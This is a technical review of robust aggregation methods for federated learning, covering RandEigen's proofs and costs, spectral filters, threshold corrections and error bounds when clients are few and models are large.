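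Lee and colleagues say RandEigen survives the 2023 attack because it does not split the vectors and has no fixed threshold. They add that the attack as implemented "overfits to sharp thresholds used by the defense". Their experiments do not show how much each property contributes, since they include no filter that has a threshold but works on whole vectors.

All the attacks also predate RandEigen, so none exploits its weaknesses. Similarly, the attacks in Zhu and colleagues' tests did not exploit the blocks. An adversary who knew that RandEigen removes vectors by their distance along one direction might spread its own vectors differently.

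RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds to aggregate one round of image updates, while the block filters took 32 to 42 seconds. Increasing the block length from 1,000 to 5,000 coordinates raised the block filter's time per round from 35 to 263 seconds, but reduces the worst-case bias by a factor of only about √5 ≈ 2.2.

The timings for BERT are less reliable. Three of the block filters' times match their MNIST times to the hundredth of a second, although BERT's vectors are 512 times as long. RandEigen took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on BERT, less than on the image networks. The language tests had a fifth as many clients but about a hundred times as much data, and the paper does not explain the shorter times.

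Lee and colleagues report using at most 0.05 gigabytes of memory beyond the data, and attribute most of it to the covariance matrix of the short vectors. But the random matrix for an image network has 262,000 × 1,248 entries, which take 1.3 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. At a billion parameters, the matrix would take 8.3 terabytes. A server can avoid storing it by generating it in pieces, but the running time then has to include generating them.

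### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues first analyse a version without projection. They assume that ε is at most 1/12 and that removing up to 5ε of the honest vectors moves their mean by at most δ = √20·σ, where σ² is the largest honest variance in any direction. They prove that the expected bias is then at most

√20·(2/ε + 2)·σ.

At ε = 1/12 the bound is 116σ. It does not depend on d, but it grows as ε shrinks, whereas the bias in the 2016 theory falls as √ε. The last column of the next table gives the dimension above which the new bound is lower than √(εd), the order of the coordinate-wise trimmed mean's bias. This comparison ignores the trimmed mean's constant.

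| Corrupted fraction ε | Proved factor for RandEigen | √ε, the order proved in 2016 | Lower than √(εd) when d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 116 | 0.29 | 162,000 |
| 0.05 | 188 | 0.22 | 706,000 |
| 0.01 | 903 | 0.10 | 82 million |
| 0.001 | 8,950 | 0.03 | 80 billion |

With one client in a hundred corrupted, the theorem therefore guarantees the image networks no better protection than a coordinate-wise rule provides. The appendix states that the bias is of order √ε, but the theorem that follows proves only the factor above.

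The growth comes from how the proof defines outliers. If more than a fraction ε of the honest vectors lay farther than 2δ/ε from their mean along some direction, removing those on one side could move the mean by more than δ, which the assumption rules out. The proof therefore treats only vectors beyond roughly this distance as outliers. It then shows that when the algorithm stops, the mean of the remaining vectors lies within about the same distance of the inliers' mean.

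This is probably too pessimistic. Corrupted vectors that make up a fraction ε of the data and lie within 2δ/ε of the honest mean can shift the overall mean by only about 2δ. A sharper proof might therefore remove the 1/ε, but getting from a constant to √ε would require a stronger assumption about the honest vectors.

The bound also holds only in expectation over the algorithm's random choices. By Markov's inequality, the bias could exceed ten times the bound in up to a tenth of runs. The theorem does not cover the main experiments, which use ε = 0.2.

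The second half of the proof, which adds the projection, has larger gaps. Lee and colleagues argue that the projected top eigenvector u is, in expectation, the top eigenvector of the short vectors' covariance matrix. They do this by equating two expected values, but the random matrix's entries have mean zero, so both sides are zero for any u and the equation gives no information about the direction that power iteration finds.

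They also bound the change in each vector's removal probability by 1/9, with probability at least 1 − 8/d^0.225. For each vector, the chance of a larger change is thus at most 48% for the image networks and 7.6% at a billion parameters. In the proof, this bound applies to the part of the vector that lies along u. But the algorithm projects the whole vector, and the rest of it, which can be thousands of times longer, adds random error to its distance along v.

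That error causes the variance d/k calculated earlier. When updates are isotropic and there are many more clients than k, the calculation contradicts a bias bound that does not depend on d. With a hundred clients the projection does little harm, but the justification for RandEigen is then the sample's low effective rank rather than the proof.

### Whether it is the first, and whether it is needed

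Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first robust aggregator with near-optimal bias whose running time is linear in nd up to logarithmic factors. They state that all earlier such aggregators take at least order nd² steps. This is wrong as a statement about theory, because Cheng, Dong, Depersin and their colleagues gave near-linear algorithms in 2018 and 2019. Lee and colleagues' comparison omits those algorithms, and it lists Hopkins and colleagues' 2020 method only with its slower bound, not with the near-linear entropy version.

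It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Lee and colleagues ran a simple program on updates with up to 134 million coordinates and published its code. The near-linear methods are complicated and need a bound on the honest variance, and researchers had tested them mostly on synthetic data or with far fewer coordinates. Su and Xu had offered a stopping rule in 2018 that needs only ε, so doing without the variance bound was not entirely new either.

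With few clients, however, the projection saves no computation. For 100 clients and a billion parameters, it takes ndk = 2.07 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds. Computing every inner product between clients takes n²d = 10¹³, about a twentieth as many, and gives the largest variance without projection error. On the hardware assumed earlier, the projection would take 21 seconds and the exact method one second. The exact method would also have taken less computation in every experiment, by a factor of about 12 for the image networks and 94 for BERT. RandEigen could use it without changing its stopping rule.

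Projection needs fewer operations only when n exceeds k, which is about 2,070 clients at a billion parameters. It also starts to lose accuracy on isotropic data at roughly that point, because d/k then exceeds the variance of order d/n that random fluctuation already causes. A server with tens of thousands of clients could instead use power iteration on the full vectors, which takes about 74nd operations per round. The projection takes 2,070nd, so it needs fewer operations than power iteration only if the filter runs for more than about 28 rounds.

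### RandEigen as a tool for removing watermarks

In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) asked whether a server could use RandEigen to filter out updates from clients that train on watermarked text, and so keep the watermark from leaving a trace in the trained model. The watermark is a statistical pattern that some language models leave in the text they generate, and it can be detected with a secret key. A model trained on such text can pick up a trace of the pattern, which lets a client prove that its data was used in training.

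In simulations, 30 clients fine-tuned models of 160 million and 410 million parameters. With two watermarking clients and ordinary averaging, the probability that the watermark's trace in the larger model arose by chance was 5 × 10⁻²⁴ on one dataset. With RandEigen, this probability rose to 0.28, so the trace was no longer detectable. RandEigen raised the models' loss by at most 0.34%.

This is independent evidence that the filter finds a small group of similar updates in models larger than BERT. It does not replicate the results on the 2023 attack, because the watermarking clients were honest clients with unusual data and did not try to hide.

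Huang and colleagues also found that about half of the clients the filter removed carried no watermark. The share was 93% when all the clients trained on generated text and the watermark introduced no bias. Random removal would give about the same share if 28 of the 30 clients had no watermark. The filter removed about 40% of the watermarking clients in this test, so it probably removed about 12 of the 30 clients overall.

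That fits the stopping rule. With two watermarking clients out of 30, RandEigen may keep removing clients until (1 − 5ε)n = 20 or fewer remain. Losing 40% of honest clients at random raises the sampling error by about 29%. The models' loss barely changed in the main tests, but all the clean clients in those tests drew their data from the same distribution, so any of them could replace the others.

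The counts are averages over the model's layers, which implies that the server filtered each layer separately. This splits the vector into blocks, one per layer, and in the worst case multiplies the bias by the square root of the number of layers. Researchers who have used RandEigen on hundreds of millions of parameters have therefore not necessarily applied it to whole vectors.

### Learning the honest directions from earlier rounds

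RandEigen treats each round separately. *SpectralKrum* describes a filter that also uses information from earlier rounds. It assumes that the averages of honest updates from successive rounds stay close to a low-dimensional space, and it estimates that space from the aggregator's recent outputs.

The server stores about 50 past outputs, drops those with extreme lengths and finds the directions in which the rest vary most. It projects each new update onto these directions and runs Krum on the resulting low-dimensional vectors. If q of the n clients are corrupted, Krum selects n − q − 2 updates. The server then computes the residual of each selected update, which is the part outside the span of these directions. It discards updates whose residuals are longer than 98% of the stored outputs' residuals and averages the others.

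The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave each client a very uneven mix of the classes. They covered seven attacks, eight other aggregators and more than 56,000 training rounds. Ordinary Krum reached 26% to 28% accuracy on average, less than the coordinate-wise median. With such uneven data, honest updates form several groups, and Krum can switch from one group to another or select a corrupted update placed between the groups.

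SpectralKrum was competitive against attackers who steered the model along a fixed direction inside the learned space or tried to shift that space gradually over many rounds. It had little advantage over simpler rules when corrupted clients trained normally on wrong labels, so that their updates stayed largely within the honest directions, or when they sent the honest mean minus a multiple of each coordinate's standard deviation. The second attack resembles the attack on every coordinate that makes the median's bias grow as √d. If the multiple is below one, the shift is shorter than an honest client's own deviation from the mean.

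The residual test may also be too strict for honest clients. A stored output is an average of many updates, so much of their individual noise cancels out. If the noise is independent between clients, the average of 78 updates has a residual about a ninth as long as one client's. Most honest updates would then exceed the limit. If no update passes, the published pseudocode keeps only the one with the shortest residual, and a corrupted client can make its residual zero by sending an update that lies inside the learned space.

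Storing the history also takes memory. At a billion parameters, fifty stored outputs take 200 gigabytes, half as much as a round of updates from 100 clients. The history gives the server information about the honest directions that a single round of a hundred vectors does not contain, but only if the earlier outputs were mostly free of corruption.

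## 2025 to 2026: far fewer clients than parameters

The model has far more parameters than a round has clients, so a round of a hundred updates contains little information about the honest directions. With a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, the 2016 guarantees need at least about 10 billion clients. Most theory did not cover the case of n far below d. A filter still has an advantage over the median there, but the advantage depends on the number of clients and the effective rank of their updates instead of on d.

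### Every honest client looks like an outlier

Suppose 100 honest clients each send a vector with d = 1 billion independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 1. Each vector has length about √d ≈ 31,600, and any two are almost perpendicular. Along the direction of one client's vector, that client lies about 31,600 from the centre, and each of the others lies only about 1 from it. The sample variance in that direction is therefore about (d + 99)/100, or 10 million, although the true variance in every direction is 1.

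The same holds for the other clients, so the sample has a variance of about d/n = 10 million in 99 directions and none in the rest. A filter has to accept this much variance, or it would remove honest clients one after another. It can still detect corrupted vectors that point the same way. If ten of the hundred vectors are identical and as far from the honest average as an honest vector is, the variance in their common direction is 0.1 × 0.9 × d, or 90 million, which is nine times the honest level.

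With far fewer clients than parameters, a "dimension-independent" bound can still grow with d. Lee and colleagues call an aggregator strong if its bias is at most β times the square root of the operator norm of Σ_S, where β does not grow with d. RandEigen's bound has this form. Σ_S is the covariance matrix of the honest vectors that the server received, not of the distribution they came from. With 90 honest isotropic vectors, its operator norm is about d/90, so even β = 1 allows a bias of 3,330.

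### The median and the filter with a hundred clients

The following figures are calculated, not measured, and assume n = 100, ε = 0.1, d = 1 billion and Gaussian honest vectors with variance 1 in every direction. The median's figures include its constants, but the filter's figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate with the constant set to 1.

The average of 100 honest vectors lies about √(d/n) ≈ 3,160 from the true mean μ. If ten clients are corrupted, the average of the other 90 lies about 3,330 from μ.

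The median adds error even when nobody attacks. In each coordinate, the median of n = 100 standard Gaussian numbers has a variance of about π/(2n), compared with 1/n for the mean. The difference between the two is uncorrelated with the mean, so its variance is about (π/2 − 1)/n ≈ 0.0057. Over a billion coordinates, this puts the median about √(0.0057 × 10⁹) ≈ 2,400 away from the mean. This error has a random direction, so it partly cancels over many rounds if clients draw fresh data.

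An attack on every coordinate adds the systematic shift of 0.14√d, or 4,400, which does not cancel. The squares of the two errors add, so the total bias is about 5,000.

For the filter, √(εd/n) gives a bias of about 1,000, and two checks give nearly the same number. First, by the variance inequality from 2016, outliers that keep the largest variance at d/n can shift the mean by at most √(0.1 × 10⁷/0.9) ≈ 1,050. Second, if the ten corrupted clients send fresh draws from the honest distribution, the mean of all 100 vectors lies about 1,050 from the average of the 90 honest ones, so no aggregator can reliably achieve a much smaller bias. The earlier proof with explicit constants, which covers ε = 0.1 and an adversary who only adds vectors, gives a weaker limit of about 3,200 on the filter's bias when scaled to an honest variance of d/90.

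In an attack at the edge of detection, ten corrupted clients wait for the honest vectors, compute their average and all send that average plus a third of a standard deviation in every coordinate. Their vectors lie about 10,500 from the honest average, much closer than the honest vectors themselves. Together they produce a variance of 10 million in their shared direction, the same as each honest client produces in its own direction. A filter loose enough to keep the honest clients therefore keeps the corrupted ones too and outputs the ordinary mean, with a bias of 1,050. The median moves by about 5,000, almost five times as far as the mean, because the false values lie above the median in nearly every coordinate.

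Now suppose the honest vectors have variance 1 in only 1,000 directions and zero variance in the others. The model still has a billion parameters, but the trace and the effective rank are both 1,000. The sampling error and both of the median's errors depend on the square root of the trace, so each falls by a factor of 1,000. Random fluctuation among 100 clients raises the largest variance from 1 to about (1 + √(1,000/100))² ≈ 17, so the filter's error term is about √(0.1 × 17) ≈ 1.3.

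| n = 100, ε = 0.1, d = 1 billion | Effective rank 1 billion | Effective rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 3,160 | 3.2 |
| Median's distance from the average, no adversary | 2,400 | 2.4 |
| Median's systematic shift under attack | 4,400 | 4.4 |
| Filter's bias, order of magnitude | 1,000 | 1.3 |

When the effective rank r is much larger than n, increasing it by a factor of a million hardly changes the comparison between the two rules. If the operator norm is 1, the median's shift is 0.14√r and the filter's bias is about √ε·(1 + √(r/n)). For r much larger than n, the ratio of the shift to the bias approaches 0.14·√(n/ε), which doesn't depend on r or d. For r much smaller than n, the ratio is about 0.14·√(r/ε). The next table gives the ratio for ε = 0.1.

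| Effective rank | 100 clients | 10,000 clients | 1 million clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 11 | 14 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | 44 | 430 |

The factor of √d ≈ 31,600 from the theory for unlimited data does not appear in this table. A ratio above 100 would require more than 50,000 clients and an effective rank in the tens of thousands or higher.

### Rates that depend on the trace

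Oliveira and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any n large enough to satisfy a condition on ε and does not require n to exceed d. With probability 1 − δ, the distance from the output to μ is at most of order

√(trace(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖·log(3/δ)/n) + ν_p·ε^(1−1/p),

where ‖Σ‖ is the operator norm and p can be any number from 2 upwards for which ν_p is finite. To get ν_p, take the average p-th power of the honest vectors' deviation from μ along the direction where it is largest, and then the p-th root. For p = 2, ν_p is the square root of the operator norm, and the last term is the familiar √ε for data with bounded variance.

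If the tails are light, the last term shrinks as p increases, up to a point. For Gaussian data with variance 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.1 at p = 2, 0.042 at p = 4 and 0.031 at p = 10, then rises again. Oliveira and colleagues' methods achieve the smallest of these values without being given p or ν_p, whereas earlier filters needed a threshold chosen for a particular class of data. This works if the server is given the covariance matrix, or if the variance is the same in every direction, even if its value is unknown. For a general unknown covariance matrix, the bound has an extra term of order √(ε‖Σ‖), and the benefit of light tails disappears.

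With few clients, this loss rarely matters. The extra term exceeds the sampling term √(trace(Σ)/n) only if the effective rank is below εn, the number of corrupted clients. In the isotropic example, the sampling term is 3,160, while the contamination term is about 0.23 with adaptation and 0.32 without it. The filter's bias of 1,000 has no separate term because the bound is on the distance to μ, and the sampling term is large enough to cover that bias.

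The condition on ε requires the weight the method may discard to be less than a third of n. That weight is (1 + η)εn plus log(3/δ) vectors, each rounded up. The margin η lies between 0 and 1, and the constants in the bound depend on it. For 100 clients and δ = 0.05, the condition allows 14 corrupted clients with η = 1 and 25 with η = 0.1. A sharper proof for this kind of method probably could not raise the limit of one third. Oliveira and colleagues cite an earlier result that, beyond this limit, the search can end at weights arbitrarily far from the best ones, and all four of their methods showed the same limit in numerical experiments.

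Each step needs one top eigenvector, which a server with 100 clients can compute from the table of inner products in about a million operations. An approximate eigenvector is good enough, but it lowers the limit slightly, from one third to 0.318 if the direction has only seven eighths of the largest variance. The number of steps depends on the length of the longest vector. With vectors 31,600 long and a fifth of the weight discarded, three of the methods would need about 8,000 steps to reduce the optimisation error to 1,000, ignoring constants. Together, those steps would take less than a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to compute the inner products.

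### Correcting the filter's threshold

A filter designed for plentiful data can do great harm when data are scarce. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) compared a wide range of estimators with n below d or not much above it. By default they used 500 vectors of 500 coordinates and corrupted a tenth of the vectors. They also varied n from 20 to 5,020 and d from 20 to 1,020, and averaged each result over five runs.

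The code that Diakonikolas and colleagues published for their 2017 experiments treats the data as corrupted if the largest variance exceeds 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1. With n = d = 500, random fluctuation alone raises the largest honest variance to about 4. The filter therefore never finds the data clean and removes vectors until only a few are left. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

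(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t = 10 leaves a margin for chance. This gives 6.0 for n = d = 500 and 10.8 for 200 vectors of 500 coordinates. They made the same change to Dong and colleagues' entropy scores, which weigh many high-variance directions at once.

The next table gives the distance to the true mean for Gaussian data with a simple corruption. The last row is the expected error of the average of the honest vectors, √(d/(0.9n)).

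| Estimator | n = 500, d = 500 | n = 200, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, old threshold | 13.5 | 17.1 |
| Filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Entropy scores, old threshold | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Entropy scores, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Lai and colleagues' algorithm | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Average of the honest vectors (calculated) | 1.05 | 1.67 |

Both methods were much less accurate than no defence with the old threshold, but with the new one they were about as accurate as the honest average and took less than a second. An estimator based on a semidefinite program had a similar error at n = d = 500 but took about 20 minutes.

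The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did much worse than the corrected filters when the outliers formed a cluster at the honest vectors' typical distance from the mean. With a high corrupted fraction, these three estimators seemed to do worse than the ordinary mean, as expected from the attack at the edge of detection. When Anderson and Phillips instead removed the most extreme honest vectors on one side, no estimator beat the ordinary mean.

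The new threshold needs a further correction for federated learning. Its simple form assumes that d/n is at most 16, but with 100 clients and a billion parameters the ratio is 10 million. The full theorem adds a term of about (√d)/n inside the bracket, which raises the threshold from 10.0 million to 12.1 million. By the variance inequality, an adversary could then shift the mean by 1,160 without detection, compared with 1,050 if the threshold were at the honest level.

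Entropy scoring was the most consistent method when the honest data were roughly Gaussian. Anderson and Phillips also tested a mixture of three equally large honest groups whose means differed by 1 in every coordinate. The filter and entropy scoring both did worse on this mixture, and Lai and colleagues' algorithm did best up to a corrupted fraction of 0.2. Anderson and Phillips suspect that some methods removed a whole honest group. This is likely, because the honest variance along the line through the three means is about 334 at d = 500, far above any threshold meant for isotropic data. Federated clients with different kinds of data could form such groups.

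The tests on real data used embeddings, the vectors neural networks use to represent words or images. In one test, the honest vectors came from 400 sentences in which "field" meant farmland, and the false ones came from sentences in which it meant an area of study. The embeddings came from four language models and had 384 to 768 coordinates. The filter failed badly on all four models, and even without corruption it was significantly worse than the ordinary mean. The entropy scores came close to the honest average, but only after the researchers added a rule that stops the algorithm once it has removed more than twice the assumed corrupted fraction. Without that rule, the error rose well above that of the honest average.

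On image embeddings of cats mixed with dogs, entropy scoring again came close to the honest average, while most other robust methods did no better than the ordinary mean. The filter still did poorly there with more data points than coordinates, probably because its threshold assumes equal variance in every direction. For these tests, Anderson and Phillips divided the data by a single number based on the trace, which cannot correct for variance concentrated in a few directions. If model updates also have a low effective rank, a filter with this threshold would remove honest clients in the same way.

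These problems are still small compared with a round of federated learning. The main embedding tests used 300 to 2,048 coordinates. Their false vectors were ordinary data of another kind rather than vectors an adversary optimised against the filter.

### Robustness measured by the operator norm

Theorists of distributed training often describe an aggregator by a single coefficient ν. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use the common definition and a stricter one. Suppose q of the n clients may be corrupted, and let S be any set of n − q vectors, with average x_S and covariance matrix Σ_S. The common definition requires, for all possible inputs,

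‖output − x_S‖² ≤ ν·trace(Σ_S).

The stricter definition replaces the trace with the operator norm:

‖output − x_S‖² ≤ ν·‖Σ_S‖.

Neither definition assumes anything about the distribution of the honest vectors. Since S can be any set of the right size, the bound holds for the set of honest clients, whichever they are.

Under the common definition, no aggregator can have a coefficient below q/(n − 2q) when q of n clients are corrupted. With ten corrupted clients in a hundred, this bound is 0.125. Gaucher and colleagues give coefficients of about 5.1 for both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median in this case. Their rule, a version of Huber's estimator that limits each vector's influence on the average, has a coefficient of 0.29.

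The trace can be up to d times the operator norm, so the stricter definition can reduce the guaranteed distance by a factor of up to √d. Gaucher and colleagues mention this factor for nearly isotropic covariance matrices. But if 90 of 100 clients are honest, their vectors vary in at most 89 directions, so the trace of Σ_S is at most 89 times its operator norm. This limits the reduction to a factor of √89 ≈ 9.4, even with a billion parameters.

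The same argument bounds the median's bias. With a coefficient of 5.1 and at most 89 directions, the bias is at most √(5.1 × 89) ≈ 21 times the square root of the operator norm of Σ_S. Lee and colleagues' classification allows a factor of order √d, or about 31,600, for such "weak" aggregators. In the isotropic example, the factor is only about 1.5, because the bias is 5,000 and the largest honest standard deviation is 3,330.

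*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) introduced a spectral filter that can meet the stricter definition. This Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter needs an upper limit on the number of corrupted clients but no bound on the honest variance. It lowers the weights in the same way as the earlier spectral filter but continues until the total weight falls below n − 2q, then outputs the weighted average from the round with the smallest maximum variance. According to Gaucher and colleagues, its coefficient under the stricter definition is of order q/(n − 2q).

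RandEigen may discard many honest clients when nobody attacks, and returning to the best round avoids this weakness. If 100 honest vectors are nearly perpendicular and equally long, the largest variance is d/100 when all have equal weight. Removing one raises it to d/99, because each of the others then has a larger share of the weight. The largest variance is therefore lowest at the start, so the filter outputs almost exactly the ordinary mean. Real updates differ in length, so the filter might still reduce the weight of the longest ones.

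Gaucher and colleagues also work out what the two definitions mean for training. They assume that the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient is at most G² + B²·‖∇F‖², where F is the average honest loss. If F has curvature at least c in every direction, gradient descent with an aggregator of coefficient ν reaches an excess loss of at most

νG²/(c·(1 − νB²)),

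provided νB² is below 1 and the step size is small enough. This matches the best possible error up to a constant for an aggregator whose coefficient is of order q/(n − 2q). But the worst cases behind that lower limit have only one dimension, where the trace and the operator norm are equal, so they do not show how the error must depend on d.

Under the stricter definition, the largest variance of the honest gradients in any one direction at the optimum replaces G², again up to constants. Suppose that G² = 1, B = 0 and c = 1, and that ten of a hundred clients are corrupted. Under the common definition, the best aggregators guarantee an excess loss of order 0.125. If the honest gradients differ equally in 89 directions, the filter's guarantee is of order 0.125/89, or 0.0014. But if they all differ along one line, because a minority of clients hold the same unusual kind of data, the guarantee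 stays of order 0.125.

This analysis treats the honest gradients as exact, apart from real differences between clients. For noisy gradients, Gaucher and colleagues point out that a server can reach the best error only if it tracks which client sent which vector. It could then average each client's gradients over many rounds. If the gradients change slowly and clients draw fresh data, averaging over 100 rounds would divide the honest standard deviation by ten. In the isotropic example, the filter's bias would fall from 1,000 to 100 and the median's systematic shift from 4,400 to 440, so the filter would keep the same relative advantage.

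### Effective rank in real updates

The effective rank of honest updates determines how much a server can gain from a filter as it adds clients, but one round is not enough to measure it well. The sample covariance of 100 updates would have an effective rank of about 58 if the true value were 1,000, and 99 if it were a billion. A good estimate would require many clients, or many rounds in which the model hardly changes.

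There is little evidence on large models, and some of it concerns a different quantity that is also called "effective rank". *FLoRIST* (2025) describes a method for fine-tuning language models with low-rank adapters. Each client sends two thin matrices whose product is the update to a weight matrix, instead of sending the full update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, adapters of rank 64 contain 524,288 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Clients could send adapters of rank up to 64, but in most layers the combined update had only 6 to 10 singular values of any importance. *FLoRIST* calls this number the "effective rank".

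That number describes the shape of one combined update, while the filter's error depends on how updates differ between clients, which can be very different. Suppose each client's update to the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is the product of a random column and a random row, drawn independently. Every update has rank 1, but the covariance across clients is isotropic over all 16.8 million entries, so its effective rank is 16.8 million. Suppose instead that all clients send the same full-rank matrix multiplied by different random numbers. Their updates then differ along a single line, so the covariance has effective rank 1.

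Adapters reduce the number of coordinates. If the updates are isotropic, going from a billion coordinates to ten million divides the sampling error, the median's shift and the filter's bias each by ten. With a hundred clients, the median's shift is still 4.4 times the filter's bias.

Unlike a full update, a low-rank adapter can be written in many ways, because doubling every entry of one thin matrix and halving every entry of the other leaves their product unchanged. Two honest clients may therefore send very different numbers for the same update, and a median or a filter applied to the thin matrices would treat them as disagreeing. A filter can avoid this by comparing the products. If the updates are B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, their inner product is the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), which the server can compute from small matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes about 520,000 multiply-adds at rank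 8, compared with 16.8 million for the full products, but it saves nothing at rank 64. A coordinate-wise median cannot use this shortcut because it needs every entry of the full products. A test of robust aggregation on adapters would therefore have to specify whether the server compares the thin matrices or their products.

### When only a few parameters change

A server also needs fewer clients if it knows that the true mean is sparse, meaning that at most k of its d coordinates are nonzero. Even the coordinate-wise median then works much better. Suppose d is a billion, n = 100, ε = 0.1, k = 1,000 and every coordinate has variance 1. Under attack, the medians of the coordinates with true mean zero are very likely to all lie between −1 and 1, so the server can set every median in that range to zero. Only the 1,000 other coordinates then contribute to the error. Each is off by at most about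 2, so the total error is at most about 60, compared with 3,330 for the average of the 90 honest vectors.

The error of such a rule still grows as √k. To remove this factor, a filter must look for outliers along sparse directions, which is much harder than finding the top eigenvector. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, report that for many kinds of data the only known polynomial-time method took at least order d⁴ steps. They reduce this to order d² for small k, with further factors that depend on k and ε. Ignoring those factors, a billion parameters would require 10¹⁸ steps, or about 28 hours on the hardware assumed earlier. A second version takes order d^1.72 steps, or about five minutes on the same basis, but needs more vectors.

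The number of vectors is the greater obstacle for a server with a hundred clients. For isotropic data with light tails, Iakovidis and Pensia require on the order of k²·log(d)/ε² vectors. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is about 2,070 at ε = 0.1 even if only one parameter changes, and 207,000 if ten do. If only the variance and the coordinates' fourth moments are bounded, the requirement is k⁴·log(d)/ε, or about two million vectors for ten parameters. Ordinary training usually changes most of a model's parameters, so k would be far larger. The estimator still works when the mean is not sparse, but its error is then comparable to that of the best approximation with k non-zero coordinates. For a dense update, that approximation could leave out most of the change.
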